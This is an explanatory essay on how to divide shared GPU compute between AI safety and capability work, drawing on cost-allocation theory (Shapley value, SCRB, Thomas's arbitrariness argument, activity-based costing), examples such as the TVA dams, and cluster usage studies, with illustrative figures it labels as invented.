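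For the mixed run, the separable costs are 3 million hours for safety and 12 million for capability, which leaves 5 million to divide. The remaining benefits are 8 − 3 = 5 million and 17 − 12 = 5 million, so the leftover hours are split equally and safety's share is 5.5 million, as under the Shapley value. The two formulas always give the same result when there are two purposes and each is worth at least its stand-alone cost.

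| Formula | Safety in the mixed run (million GPU-hours) | TVA navigation ($ million) | TVA flood control ($ million) | TVA power ($ million) | Properties it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 117.8 | 100.8 | 194.0 | Staying in the core |
| Proportion to stand-alone cost | 6.4 | 121.7 | 104.8 | 186.1 | Additivity; staying in the core |
| SCRB | 5.5 | 117.5 | 99.2 | 196.0 | Never lowering a charge when the total rises; additivity; staying in the core |

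The three formulas put power's share of the TVA total between 45% and 48%, although the core allows anything from 27% to 61%. Their agreement doesn't make these figures more accurate, because all three formulas use the same cost estimates and give results near the middle of the core's range.

In a March 1954 agreement, two US government departments and the Federal Power Commission accepted SCRB as one of three cost allocation methods for multipurpose dams, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1*. A later Corps presentation describes it as the preferred method. The Bureau of Reclamation (2020) used it to update the cost allocation of the Central Valley Project, a federal water system in California, for the first time since 1975.

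SCRB's theoretical record is worse. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, explain that SCRB can produce allocations outside the core because it ignores groups of two or more purposes that leave out at least two others. In the Swedish project, it charged the three neighboring groups a total of 29.80 million crowns, over 2.5 million more than they would have paid to supply themselves together.

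SCRB can also lower one purpose's charge when the project goes over budget. Young raises the TVA total to $515 million to make the example work, then adds a $3 million overrun. Navigation's charge rises by about $1.2 million and flood control's by about $2 million, but power's falls by about $170,000. If an AI company used SCRB to divide a run with three or more purposes, a crash that wasted compute could lower the reported cost of safety. Young and colleagues conclude that SCRB may be one of the worst methods from a normative point of view.

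The nucleolus is a formula that always stays in the core when there is one. It makes the gain from sharing as large as possible for the group that gains least. For the mixed run it too gives 5.5. But it isn't additive, and in the Swedish project an overrun of 4 million crowns would have lowered one group's charge by about half a million. Young proves that with five or more purposes, no method can both always stay in the core and guarantee that raising the cost of one combination never lowers the charge to a purpose in it.

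### Estimating the limits for AI training

The range of 3 to 8 depends on two runs that the company never made. Companies seldom make such runs, and these two would together take 25 million GPU-hours, more than the run whose compute is being divided.

Each added purpose roughly doubles the number of costs to estimate. The 18 Swedish municipalities could have formed 262,143 groups, so Young and colleagues combined the municipalities into six units, which left 63 costs to estimate. They could calculate those costs from standard formulas for moving and treating water. A training run whose reward has ten parts has 1,023 possible combinations of those parts, and developers have no formula as dependable for estimating the costs of combinations they haven't tried.

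The usual substitute is an ablation, which repeats an experiment with one ingredient removed. At a hundredth of the size, the company might find that the full mix takes 0.20 million hours and the version without harmlessness takes 0.17 million. Multiplying the difference of 0.03 million hours by 100 recovers the incremental cost of 3 million hours only if the two kinds of training scale in the same way. A larger model might learn to refuse dangerous requests from fewer examples, or it might need more training because it has more dangerous abilities to guard.

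Incremental cost is particularly sensitive to such errors because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the estimate of 17 million is off by up to 5% either way, the incremental cost could be anywhere from 2.15 to 3.85 million. A 5% error in the stand-alone estimate of 8 million moves the upper limit by only 0.4 million.

Stand-alone cost has a different problem, because it is hard to define harmlessness alone. A model that refuses every request is harmless by a crude standard and might take only 1 million hours to train. Separate runs would then total 18 million hours, less than the 20 million for the shared run, and no split could pass Faulhaber's test. But separate runs would produce one useful model and one safe model, and the company needs a single model that is both. TVA's purposes were easier to separate, since a dam for navigation and another for power could each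 do its job. To make the harmlessness-only run comparable, the company would have to require the model to answer ordinary requests too, so the run would include some training for helpfulness.

Pre-training has a much larger effect on the upper limit. Safety's stand-alone cost has so far excluded it, on the assumption that the pre-trained model already exists. A safety project that truly stood alone would have to pay for its own pre-trained model, and some safety research may need one as capable as the model customers use.

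Without pre-release evaluation and idle time, the invented quarter has 84 million hours. Capability alone would need 40 million for pre-training, 17 million for post-training and 20 million for experiments, or 77 million in total. Safety's incremental cost is therefore the remaining 7 million. Its stand-alone cost is 12 million for post-training and experiments, plus the hours to pre-train whatever model it needs. The table gives the results as shares of all 100 million hours.

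| Pre-training that safety would need alone | Safety's stand-alone cost (million GPU-hours) | Range of safety share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because a model already exists | 12 | 7–12% | 9.5% |
| A small model, 10 million hours | 22 | 7–22% | 14.5% |
| The full model, 40 million hours | 52 | 7–52% | 29.5% |

If safety needs the full model, the upper limit rules out almost no serious proposal. The lower limit stays at 7% throughout, because the company would pay for pre-training with or without safety work. The lower limit is more useful to readers of published figures, provided the company can support it with ablations.

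The last column follows the pattern Young describes for airport runways. A runway has to suit the largest aircraft that uses it. The Shapley value divides the cost of a runway for the smallest aircraft among all landings, then divides the extra cost of each longer runway among only the landings that need it. For Birmingham airport in 1968–69, this method would have charged a Boeing 707 about 33 times as much per landing as a Fokker Friendship. In the same way, safety and capability would each pay half the cost of the pre-training they both need, and capability would pay for the rest. The comparison assumes that the larger model serves safety research at least as well as the smaller one.

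*Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) reports that, for TVA's first dams, large changes in how accountants divided common costs had much less effect on each purpose's share of the total. Direct costs go to the same purpose under every formula, so a questionable division of common costs matters less when direct costs make up more of the total. It matters more for an AI company if pre-training, its largest item, is a common cost.

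SCRB limits the stand-alone cost by replacing it with the purpose's benefit when the benefit is smaller. If the company would give up at most 20 million hours for its safety work, the upper limit drops from 52 million to 20 million, whatever size of model a separate project would need. TVA could estimate the benefit of navigation from what shippers would save on freight. Safety has no market price, so the company would have to choose the figure that sets its own limit.

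Someone also has to decide what counts as one purpose. Young imagines a mathematician on a lecture tour who gives three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago, and asks whether the airfare should be divided among the three sponsors or the six lectures. Capability work can likewise be counted as one purpose or several. If the company treats coding and conversation as two purposes, and both need the full pre-trained model, the Shapley value assigns safety a third of pre-training instead of half, or about 13 million hours instead of 20 million. Safety's lower and upper limits stay the same, because they depend on the total compute needed for capability work, not on how many parts the company divides it into.

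## The argument that any joint-cost split is arbitrary

Safety's share of the mixed run is either 5.5 or 6.4 million GPU-hours, depending on the formula, even though the cost estimates are the same. Arthur Thomas argued that disagreements like this one have no right answer. In two studies for the American Accounting Association, published in 1969 and 1974, he concluded that the allocations in companies' financial statements are arbitrary and that accountants should stop making them.

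Thomas concentrated on depreciation, which spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years a company uses it. A company that buys a delivery truck for $50,000 and keeps it for five years might record a cost of $10,000 each year. But the truck earns nothing without a driver, fuel and something to deliver, so nobody can tell how much of a year's revenue comes from the truck. Without knowing that, nobody can determine how much of its cost belongs to that year.

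The argument goes like this:

1. The inputs a company pays for interact, so together they achieve something different from the sum of what each would achieve alone.
2. A justified allocation must be additive, unambiguous and defensible. The charges have to add up to the total cost, the method has to give only one answer, and there has to be a conclusive argument for choosing it over every rival.
3. When inputs interact, several methods are additive and unambiguous, but none is defensible against the others.
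4. No observation could show that one of these methods is right and the others wrong.

Thomas called such allocations *incorrigible*, meaning that facts about the outside world can neither confirm nor refute them.

### The premises applied to a training run

If harmlessness alone took 8 million GPU-hours, helpfulness alone took 12 million and the two together took 20 million, the Shapley value, SCRB and proportional division would all assign 8 million to safety. In the invented run, doing both together saves 5 million hours, and any difference between the formulas' results comes from how they divide that saving.

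Claiming that two purposes interact, however, requires defining them first. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer makes it less likely to mislead people and more useful to customers. Suppose the 17 million hours for helpfulness include some of this honesty training, and a run without honesty or harmlessness training would take 14 million. If honesty counts as safety, safety's incremental cost is 6 million hours instead of 3 million. Logging every prompt in the run would not settle which definition the company should use.

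Additivity, Thomas's word for what Shapley's axioms call full allocation, is the easiest requirement to give up. The two stand-alone costs add up to 25 million hours and the two incremental costs to 15 million, so neither pair adds up to the actual 20 million. But the company could report 3 million hours for safety, 12 million for capability and 5 million for both without using an allocation key. Thomas's argument doesn't apply to such a report, but anyone who wants a single safety share has to accept a range instead.

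Charging each purpose what it adds fails the requirement that a method give only one answer, because harmlessness adds 8 million hours if it comes first and 3 million if it comes last. Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, shows the same problem with depreciation. Two projects cost $1,000 and $500 separately, or $1,484 together. Callen calculates each year's depreciation as the year's cash flow minus a return on the money still invested. In the first year this gives $178 for the larger project alone and $54 for the smaller one alone, but $227 for the pair, $5 less than the sum. The cash flows don't determine which project should be treated as the addition. If it is the larger project, that project gets $173 and the smaller one $54. If it is the smaller project, the larger one gets $178 and the smaller one $49.

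Even the incremental cost of 3 million hours depends on a counterfactual. It assumes that without harmlessness training, the company would have stopped at 17 million hours. But a company with a fixed allotment of 20 million hours might have used the other 3 million to train for more helpfulness. In that case, safety training would have added no hours to the run but would have left the model slightly less capable than it could have been. An accountant has to choose between these counterfactuals before measuring the incremental cost.

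Defensibility is the hardest requirement to meet, because it requires deciding how to split the 5 million hours saved. The Shapley value divides them equally, which seems fair to someone who thinks of safety and capability as two partners in a project. Someone who thinks every GPU-hour should get the same discount would find proportional division fair. Both views are reasonable, and neither conclusively rules out the other.

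Better formulas make this requirement harder to satisfy, because each one is another alternative to rule out. Balachandran and Ramakrishnan (1981) pointed out an apparent weakness in Moriarity's method of dividing costs in proportion to each division's best alternative. They combined it with a method by Louderback to get a model that stays in the core, and also proposed a modified Shapley value. Accountants who want to avoid that weakness therefore have at least two more methods to choose between.

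### Incorrigible and uncertain

Incorrigibility is different from uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how many GPU-hours a harmlessness-only run would take, but the company could find out by doing one. Suppose it did both a harmlessness-only run and a helpfulness-only run, and they took exactly 8 million and 17 million GPU-hours. The Shapley value and proportional division both use these numbers as inputs, so the experiments would confirm the inputs but give no reason to choose 5.5 million over 6.4 million, or the reverse.

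An auditor can check the log to see whether the run took 20 million GPU-hours. The company could test, at great expense, whether dropping harmlessness would have saved 3 million of those hours, once it has said what it would have done instead. But no one can test whether safety's fair share of the run was 5.5 million GPU-hours unless people have already agreed on what makes a share fair.

Thomas's premises do not show that all splits are equally good, although Callen reads the argument that way. The stand-alone test is a strong objection to the equal split, even though it doesn't identify the best alternative. The test is itself a choice, as Thomas could reply, but it is hard to see what it would mean to say that safety cost 10 million hours when the company could have had the same safety for 8 million.

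### The range of ambiguity

Thomas used the term *range of ambiguity* for how much the amount charged to a particular recipient can vary with the choice of allocation method. The term applies where several methods are available and nobody can give conclusive reasons for choosing one.

The width of the range depends on which methods are allowed into the comparison.

| Methods allowed | Safety's charge for the mixed run (million GPU-hours) |
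|---|---|
| Any split that adds up to the total | 0 to 20 |
| Splits that charge no purpose more than its stand-alone cost | 3 to 8 |
| The Shapley value, SCRB and proportional division | 5.5 to 6.4 |

A company could make its figure look precise by comparing only formulas that tend to agree. The middle row is the most informative because it excludes only the splits that face a specific objection. Better measurements can correct its two limits, but the limits will meet only if the saving from sharing turns out to be zero.

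Thomas defined the range of defensible charges separately for each recipient, and comparing the ranges shows that ambiguity is a bigger problem for the smaller purpose. The ranges for safety and capability are both 5 million hours wide, but the highest defensible charge is about 2.7 times the lowest for safety and about 1.4 times the lowest for capability. A developer that uses little compute for safety could therefore report a run's capability compute fairly precisely but its safety compute with hardly any precision.

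So an allocation can be arbitrary and still have bounds, though the bounds help more for some costs than others. If safety research needs the same pre-trained model as the product, safety's share of pre-training could be anywhere from 0 to 40 million hours, and Thomas's argument applies to the whole amount.

### Credit for Anthropic's acceleration

A dispute in November 2026 had the same structure, but concerned credit for progress rather than cost. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending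 on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI's part is less than half. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

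Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the company doubles R&D compute to match. Labor alone would raise the pace of progress by 46%, and compute alone would raise it by 37%. Together they raise it by 100%, so the remaining 17 percentage points come from having both. Counting labor first gives it 46% of the credit, and counting it second gives it 63%. Dividing the credit according to the exponents gives labor 55%. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives AI 44%.

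The 80% figure can still be right under a different counterfactual. If Anthropic expanded its R&D compute only because AI had given researchers more experiments to run, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labor nor the extra compute, and AI gets the credit for both. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a similar model with equal exponents and holds compute fixed. Doubling the rate at which researchers find improvements would then take about four times as much labor, and labor would get all the credit because nothing else had changed.

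Part of this dispute is factual. Anthropic knows how much its R&D compute grew, and its planning documents might show whether it would have grown anyway. Outsiders can't check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. Even with full access, people would have to decide whether to credit AI with compute that Anthropic bought because of AI.

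### Can axioms remove the arbitrariness?

Callen replied to Thomas that a method is justified if it alone satisfies reasonable criteria. For depreciation, Callen lists three. A project that doesn't interact with the rest of the company keeps the depreciation it would have had alone. Two projects that don't interact with each other get the same total whether the accountant considers them together or separately. Projects with the same costs and revenues get the same depreciation. Only the Shapley value meets all three, so in the two-project example it sets the first year's depreciation at about $175 and $52.

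This answers Thomas for anyone who accepts the criteria. If a developer, its auditor and its critics agreed on them before seeing the numbers, none of them could later call the result an arbitrary choice by the developer. But that defence would depend on their agreement. Callen acknowledges this, writing that without a uniquely justifiable method such as the Shapley value, Thomas is probably correct.

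Other criteria single out other splits. In *Allocation of Shared Costs*, Billera and Heath (1982) proved that exactly one procedure for finding costs per unit has four desirable properties. It charges each unit of a product the average of that product's marginal cost as all outputs grow from zero to their actual levels in fixed proportions. On the imaginary farm with constant returns to scale, marginal costs stay the same throughout, so the procedure gives the marginal-cost charges of 18 for wool and 32 for mutton. The Shapley value, the only method that satisfies a different set of axioms, charges them 20 and 30, because producing the wool alone would cost 30 and the mutton alone 40.

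Billera and Heath's procedure works only for outputs measured in units, so it can't be applied to safety until someone finds a unit for it. The Shapley value is easier to apply to training because it can be calculated from just the costs of the different combinations. Ease of use is a sensible reason to choose a convention, but it doesn't meet Thomas's demand for a conclusive argument.

Anyone who accepts the Shapley value must also decide what to apply it to. Callen says that accountants can use it to divide the cash flows and then calculate depreciation, or calculate depreciation first and then divide that, and treats the two as equivalent. The results differ because the calculation uses each project's rate of return, and rates of return don't add up the way cash does. The difference is less than a dollar a year in the example, but it could be larger for projects with stronger interactions.

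In *Arbitrary and Incorrigible Allocations* (1976), Eckel thought Thomas had assumed that accounting statements are meant to describe market values. If they aren't, Eckel proposed, accountants could redefine income so that one allocation method clearly produces the number they want, rather than give up allocation.

For AI compute, the equivalent of Eckel's approach would be to define the safety share as the incremental cost of safety. The mixed run would then contribute 3 million hours, and an experiment could prove that number wrong because its meaning is settled in advance. But the definition would leave out all 5 million hours that the two purposes share, and if the developer measured capability the same way, the two shares would not add up to the whole run. Some readers would also object that they wanted to know how much compute serves safety, not how much the company would save without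 it.

### Useful without being true

Thomas accepted that an arbitrary allocation can be highly useful for a specific purpose even when unsuitable for general use. This gave managers a reason to keep using allocations inside the company, but it did not change the case against them in published financial statements.

Zimmerman, in *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (1979), asked why companies allocate costs. An allocation may work like a lump-sum tax. If head office charges a division for part of its overhead, the division's manager has less left for perks such as an expensive office. An allocation may also stand in for costs that are hard to observe. When someone starts a large job on a busy computer, other people wait longer, but the person who started the job isn't charged for the delay. A charge for using the computer may approximate that cost.

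*Cost Allocation Revisited* (1989) supports Zimmerman's idea with a model in which a manager must choose the capacity of a shared computing or communications system without knowing how much people will want to use it. The paper compares accounting rules by how well they reveal this demand and how efficiently the company then buys and uses capacity. Its main result favors cost allocation, provided an anonymous reporting scheme accompanies it. An AI developer deciding how many chips to buy for its research teams faces a similar problem, since each team knows more about its own needs than the people running the cluster do.

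A company can test whether an internal charge is useful by introducing it and seeing whether teams cancel low-value jobs or waiting times fall. If nothing changes, the charge has failed, whatever formula produced it. Such effects are a good reason to allocate costs, but they don't refute Thomas, because a lump-sum tax would discourage perks just as well even if the amount had nothing to do with any shared cost.

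Internal charges can also mislead when used as public evidence of compute use. Suppose cluster managers charge 1.3 credits per GPU-hour in busy weeks and 1 credit at other times. A safety team that runs 1 million GPU-hours of experiments in busy weeks gets a bill for 1.3 million credits. The higher price may sensibly encourage the team to wait for a quieter week. But if the company published credits as though they were GPU-hours, the team would appear to have used 30% more compute than it did.

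As Thomas argued in *Goals for Joint-Cost Allocation* (1982), the literature sets incompatible goals for joint-cost allocation. The credits show one such conflict, between influencing what teams do and describing what they did. Young's proof about methods that stay in the core showed that even two fairness goals can conflict. A developer may not be able to find a single safety figure that works well for guiding its managers, satisfying a regulator and informing the public.

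### Stopping or amending

Thomas's recommendation to stop allocating costs is impractical for many organizations. Young and colleagues acknowledged the argument that joint costs cannot be divided in an economically justifiable way, but pointed out that people usually have to divide a project's costs among its beneficiaries anyway. For example, towns that build a waterworks together have to pay the full bill even if no theory gives them a satisfactory way to split it.

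Grinyer and Kouhy (1993), in *Matching and incorrigibility*, also treated Thomas's problem as unresolved and potentially important, but they looked for ways to reduce it within existing practice. They proposed gradual changes to matching, the accounting rule that sets costs against the revenues they helped to earn, and to how people interpret it. They started from generally accepted accounting principles, which they expected to reflect practitioners' views and which company law already incorporated.

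That is a reasonable approach when investors, tax authorities and courts already depend on a set of conventions, since replacing them all at once would be expensive. But this doesn't show that the conventions are correct, and it is a weaker argument for AI compute, where no comparable conventions exist. Unlike the towns, a developer has no bill it must divide. It pays for the whole cluster itself and can publish the hours of a mixed run as a separate item. It has to choose an allocation key only if it has promised a safety share or someone requires it to report one. The people who write that promise or requirement can choose the key before the developer knows which one would make its figure look best.

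## Allocation by use and activity-based costing of a GPU cluster

The easiest way to divide a cluster's shared costs is by GPU-hours, which the scheduler already records. Suppose the cluster cost $270 million in the invented quarter, including electricity, staff and buildings. Jobs used 88 million GPU-hours, so each GPU-hour costs about $3.07. The safety-only experiments used 4 million GPU-hours, so they are charged $12.3 million, or 4.5% of the total.

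This allocation key suits common costs but can't divide a joint cost. At the same rate, the mixed post-training run costs $61 million, and someone still has to decide how much of that was for safety.

A single rate is also accurate only if every GPU-hour uses the same amount of electricity, network traffic and staff time. Martin's *The Traditional Two Stage Cost Allocation Approach* gives the equivalent condition for a factory: a product that uses 10% of one indirect resource must use 10% of all of them. Clusters don't meet this condition, because a pre-training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data, while a test of a finished model may occupy a single server and leave its chips idle much of the time.

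### Activity-based costing

Robin Cooper and Robert Kaplan developed *activity-based costing* in the late 1980s for companies whose products make unequal demands on overhead. It has four steps:

1. Sort the shared costs into pools, one for each activity.
2. Choose a *cost driver* for each pool, meaning a measured quantity such as GPU-hours or number of jobs.
3. Divide the cost of the pool by the total quantity of its driver to get a rate.
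4. Charge each product, or each purpose, the rate times the quantity it used.

In Martin's example, a product uses 30% of a department's power, 15% of its engineering work and 20% of its maintenance. A single rate cannot match all three percentages, but three cost pools can if each has its own driver.

Some costs don't grow with output at all. Management And Accounting Web summarizes Cooper and Kaplan's hierarchy of four levels, which has close parallels in a cluster:

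- **Unit level:** costs that rise with each unit produced, such as the electricity for an extra hour of training.
- **Batch level:** costs of each batch, whatever its size, such as loading a model at the start of a job.
- **Product-sustaining level:** costs of keeping a product line going, such as maintaining the software for one kind of experiment.
- **Facility-sustaining level:** costs of having the plant at all, such as the building and its guards.

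Batch-level costs can be large for small jobs. A team that splits a test into ten short jobs, for example, loads the model ten times. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes six months of work at Acme, a datacenter of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In one coding test of a small model, loading the model and preparing data took 29.5% of the time. Checking the programs the model had written took another 19%, during which the chip was idle.

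It can also be unclear who caused a batch-level cost. In factories, a small order often interrupts a large one, and workers then have to set up the machines again for the large order. Journal of Accountancy objects to charging that second setup to the large order, which wouldn't have needed it without the interruption. Likewise, if an urgent pre-release test takes chips from a pre-training run, the accountant has a good reason to charge the restart to the test.

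Kaplan and Anderson (2003), in *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing*, proposed a version that needs only two kinds of estimate: the cost of an hour of capacity and the time each task takes. A time equation handles the differences between tasks. For a model test it might be

minutes = 6 + (questions ÷ 60) + 20 if the answers include programs to check.

The hourly rate should be based on *practical capacity*, the time people or machines can realistically work, which managers often set at 80 to 85% of the theoretical maximum. In an example on Management And Accounting Web, a service department costs $560,000 a quarter and its 28 employees can work about 700,000 minutes, so a minute costs $0.80. If they work only 500,000 minutes, customers still pay $0.80 a minute, and the accounts show the remaining $160,000 as the cost of unused capacity. Dividing by the minutes actually worked would raise the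 rate to $1.12, so customers would pay more because others had used the department less.

For the invented cluster, suppose that of the 12 million idle and failed hours, 6 million were held in reserve, 4 million were lost to failures, and 2 million went unused. Practical capacity is then 90 million hours, and the rate is $3.00 an hour. The safety-only experiments cost $12 million, and the $6 million of unused capacity remains a separate item.

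### Pools and drivers for a cluster

The table divides the same $270 million into pools. Chips cost $180 million, or $1.80 for each of the 100 million hours. The percentages for safety are invented too.

| Pool | Cost ($ million) | Driver | Safety-only experiments' part of the driver | Charge ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 158.4 | GPU-hours, adjusted for chip type | 4.5% | 7.2 |
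| Failures and restarts | 7.2 | GPU-hours × chips in the job | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| Reserved spares | 10.8 | Size of the largest runs | 0% | 0.0 |
| Chips nobody used | 3.6 | None | – | – |
| Power and cooling | 30.0 | Metered energy | 3% | 0.9 |
| Network | 24.0 | Peak traffic between servers | 1% | 0.2 |
| Storage | 6.0 | Terabytes kept × days | 5% | 0.3 |
| Engineers | 15.0 | Hours of support | 10% | 1.5 |
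| Buildings and management | 15.0 | None | – | – |
| **Total** | **270.0** | | | **10.1** |

The experiments' charge falls from $12.3 million to $10.1 million, or 4.0% of the costs that have a driver. The change is modest because chips make up most of the cost. But the result depends on the choice of drivers, even for small cost pools. If safety researchers run many small experiments, they might account for 30% of all jobs. Charging engineers' time by number of jobs would then add $3 million and raise safety's share to 5.2%, higher than under the single rate.

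Two of the cost pools have no driver that reflects cause. Running one more experiment doesn't make the building larger, and no job causes the hours that nobody used. Martin writes that when accountants can't identify a cause, they often turn to fairness, for instance by charging whoever can best bear the cost, and that one could argue for not allocating such costs at all. For a published safety share, it is better to assign these costs to no purpose and show the amount, because any split would reflect the accountant's idea of fairness rather than the work done.

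Reserved hours are a poor measure of electricity use. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 chips in a university cluster every second for 31 days. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, chips were active for 61% of the time, had a program loaded but did almost nothing for 15%, and had no program loaded for 24%. The active time used 83% of the energy, and the time with a program loaded but inactive used 10%. A chip therefore used about twice as much energy in an active hour as in an hour with an inactive program loaded, and almost five times as much as in an hour with no program loaded.

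Small jobs tend to leave their GPUs idle for a larger share of the time. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) studied an 800-GPU Japanese cluster during a project to build medical language models. Median GPU utilization was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 servers and 23.4% for single-server jobs, which included data preparation and model evaluation. Charging electricity by GPU-hours would therefore make small experiments and tests pay for energy that the large training runs used.

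In one of Acme's two clusters, network cards were idle more than 60% of the time and rarely used over a quarter of their bandwidth when active. Companies still pay for fast links because large runs exchange data in bursts, and slow links would leave thousands of chips idle. Peak traffic is therefore a better cost driver than total traffic, but only a rough one, because many jobs share the network once it is built. A job that runs on a single server doesn't need the links between servers.

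*SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that for jobs on more than 32 chips, the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of chips. A job on 10,000 chips thus fails 100 times as often as a job on 100, and each failure stops 100 times as many chips. If each failure wastes an hour on lost progress and restarting, the large job loses 10,000 times as many GPU-hours per day while using only 100 times as many. The driver in the table therefore multiplies GPU-hours by job size. This probably overcharges the largest runs somewhat, because engineers can limit the losses by saving progress more often.

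Failures also depend on the hardware. Konishi and colleagues counted 21 faults in three months, 9 of them in the chips themselves. A team assigned a faulty server doesn't cause the failure, so charging that team for the lost hours would be wrong.

A job's logged status is a bad guide to waste. In the Japanese cluster, failed jobs took 0.3% of GPU time and cancelled jobs took 73.5%. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers set a generous time limit for each run and stop it once the model has learned enough. An accountant who put all cancelled jobs in the failure pool would therefore treat most of the project's training as waste.

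A company decides how many spare chips to keep mainly based on its largest runs, because a stalled run of 20,000 chips is so expensive. But the spares protect smaller jobs too, so charging them only to the large runs is a judgment about why the company keeps them. Engineers can log the time they spend helping a particular team. The cost of their work on the cluster as a whole can't be traced to teams this way, so it belongs in the same category as the cost of the buildings.

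### Three treatments of the idle hours

Spreading the 12 million idle and failed hours over the other 88 million raises every line by 13.6%. The alternative is to keep those hours separate, or to charge out only those with a plausible cause. The last column of the table shows the second option, with the spares charged to the two large runs in proportion to their hours. It assumes that the pre-training run used 20,000 chips, the mixed run 10,000 and every other job 200.

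| Work (million GPU-hours) | Idle hours separate | Idle hours spread by use | Idle hours charged by cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 40.0 | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| Mixed post-training run | 20.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 |
| Capability experiments | 20.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| Safety-only experiments | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Pre-release evaluation | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Idle and failed time | 12.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

For the safety-only experiments the difference is half a percentage point, but spreading idle time by use causes a bigger problem when quarters are compared. Suppose the next pre-training run takes 20 million hours instead of 40 million and the freed chips stand idle. The safety team does the same work as before, but its share after spreading rises from 4.5% to 5.9%. If idle time is kept separate, the share stays at 4%. A company that spreads idle time could therefore report growing attention to safety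 when the only change was that its other projects used less compute.

Cooper and Kaplan would also have kept unused hours separate. According to *Annotated Bibliography*, they argued in 1988 that companies should not charge products for excess capacity or for research and development on new products. The second exclusion wouldn't work for a research cluster because it would remove nearly all the costs.

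None of these treatments works if the log is incomplete. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) publishes GPU-hours for each training stage of a released model, about 53,200 in total, but excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. The 763 hours listed for reinforcement learning, 1.4% of the total, cover only the run that produced the released model. The figure for one other stage covers all the time its chips were allocated, including startup and recovery. These figures are useful for estimating the GPU-hours needed to train the model again, but a safety share calculated from them would miss most exploratory work, where a good deal of safety research is likely to be.

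### Chips of different types

The ratio for converting hours on older chips can change the safety share considerably. Konishi and colleagues planned their cluster using an estimate that Nvidia's H100 trains language models roughly two to three times as fast as the older A100. If the invented company ran its safety-only experiments on A100s and everything else on H100s, the experiments' 4 million hours would count as 1.3 to 2 million H100 hours, and their share of the hours used would drop from 4.5% to 1.6–2.3%.

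That effect is much larger than the effect of any choice about idle time, and it matters most if safety teams tend to get the older chips. A company should therefore publish raw hours by chip type along with the converted total.

The right conversion ratio depends on the job and the cost pool. A test that spends half its time loading data and checking programs gains little from a faster chip during that half, so converting by speed understates how long it would have occupied an H100. For the chip pool, rental prices may be a better guide than speed because they reflect what the company could have paid for other capacity. Metered energy needs no conversion.

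### Jobs or hours

Counting jobs can give the opposite picture of a cluster's use from counting hours. Acme had two clusters for language models, Kalos and Seren, with about 4,700 A100s between them. The Kalos figures cover March to August 2023 and come from *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*. The figures for the Japanese cluster are mostly from early 2025 and come from Konishi and colleagues.

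| Cluster | Type of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Kalos | Pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| SAKURAONE | One server | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| SAKURAONE | 17 or more servers | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Dividing Kalos's cost by number of jobs would charge evaluation 116 times as much as dividing it by GPU-hours. GPU-hours are clearly the better driver for the cost of the chips, since an evaluation job typically needed fewer than 4 chips and a pre-training job often needed over 100. The number of jobs is a better driver for the cost of starting and tracking them.

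These traces are historical, and their proportions don't carry over to leading developers today. Pre-training took 69.5% of GPU time in Seren, where people also fine-tuned models and built some that handle images. Epoch AI estimates that experiments dominated OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests that pre-training's share there was even smaller. The two studies also don't separate safety work from capability work. Acme's evaluation jobs tested accuracy as well as fairness and toxicity, and most of them tracked how well a model was learning during pre-training.

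The difference between a category's share of jobs and its share of hours is more durable, because it comes from running many short tests alongside a few very large runs. A developer that wants to look committed to safety could truthfully report that a third of its jobs were safety tests, even if those jobs used less than 1% of its compute.

### Requests that share a chip

GPU-hours are easy to assign when each job runs on its own chips. But when a model answers requests, the server usually processes many of them in a batch. If safety testers and product testers query the same model, their requests may run on the same chip at the same time, and the power meter shows only the total.

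Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, measured how well simple usage rules divide the energy used by a batch among its requests. They took groups of eight requests and ran all 255 subsets of each group, reading the chip's power every tenth of a second and subtracting the power it draws when idle. The Shapley value requires the energy of every combination, which these runs provided but which developers lack for training runs. They repeated this for 80 groups, using four models and four kinds of task, once with all requests starting together and once with staggered arrivals.

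Processing eight requests together took 1,989 joules on average, compared with 8,532 joules when they were processed one at a time. The most common rule divides the energy in proportion to each request's tokens. Measured against the Shapley value, this rule assigned about 22% of the energy to the wrong requests when they started together and 23% when they were staggered. Dividing in proportion to the energy each request uses when run alone misassigned 8% and 10%, but it requires running every request separately. In the worst group, the token rule assigned 2,528 joules to a request with a very long prompt, while the Shapley value assigned it 975.

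The token rule did much better on ordinary chat, where requests resemble one another, and worst on artificial mixtures of short and long requests. This matches Martin's condition for a single overhead rate, that charging by use is accurate when the users are alike.

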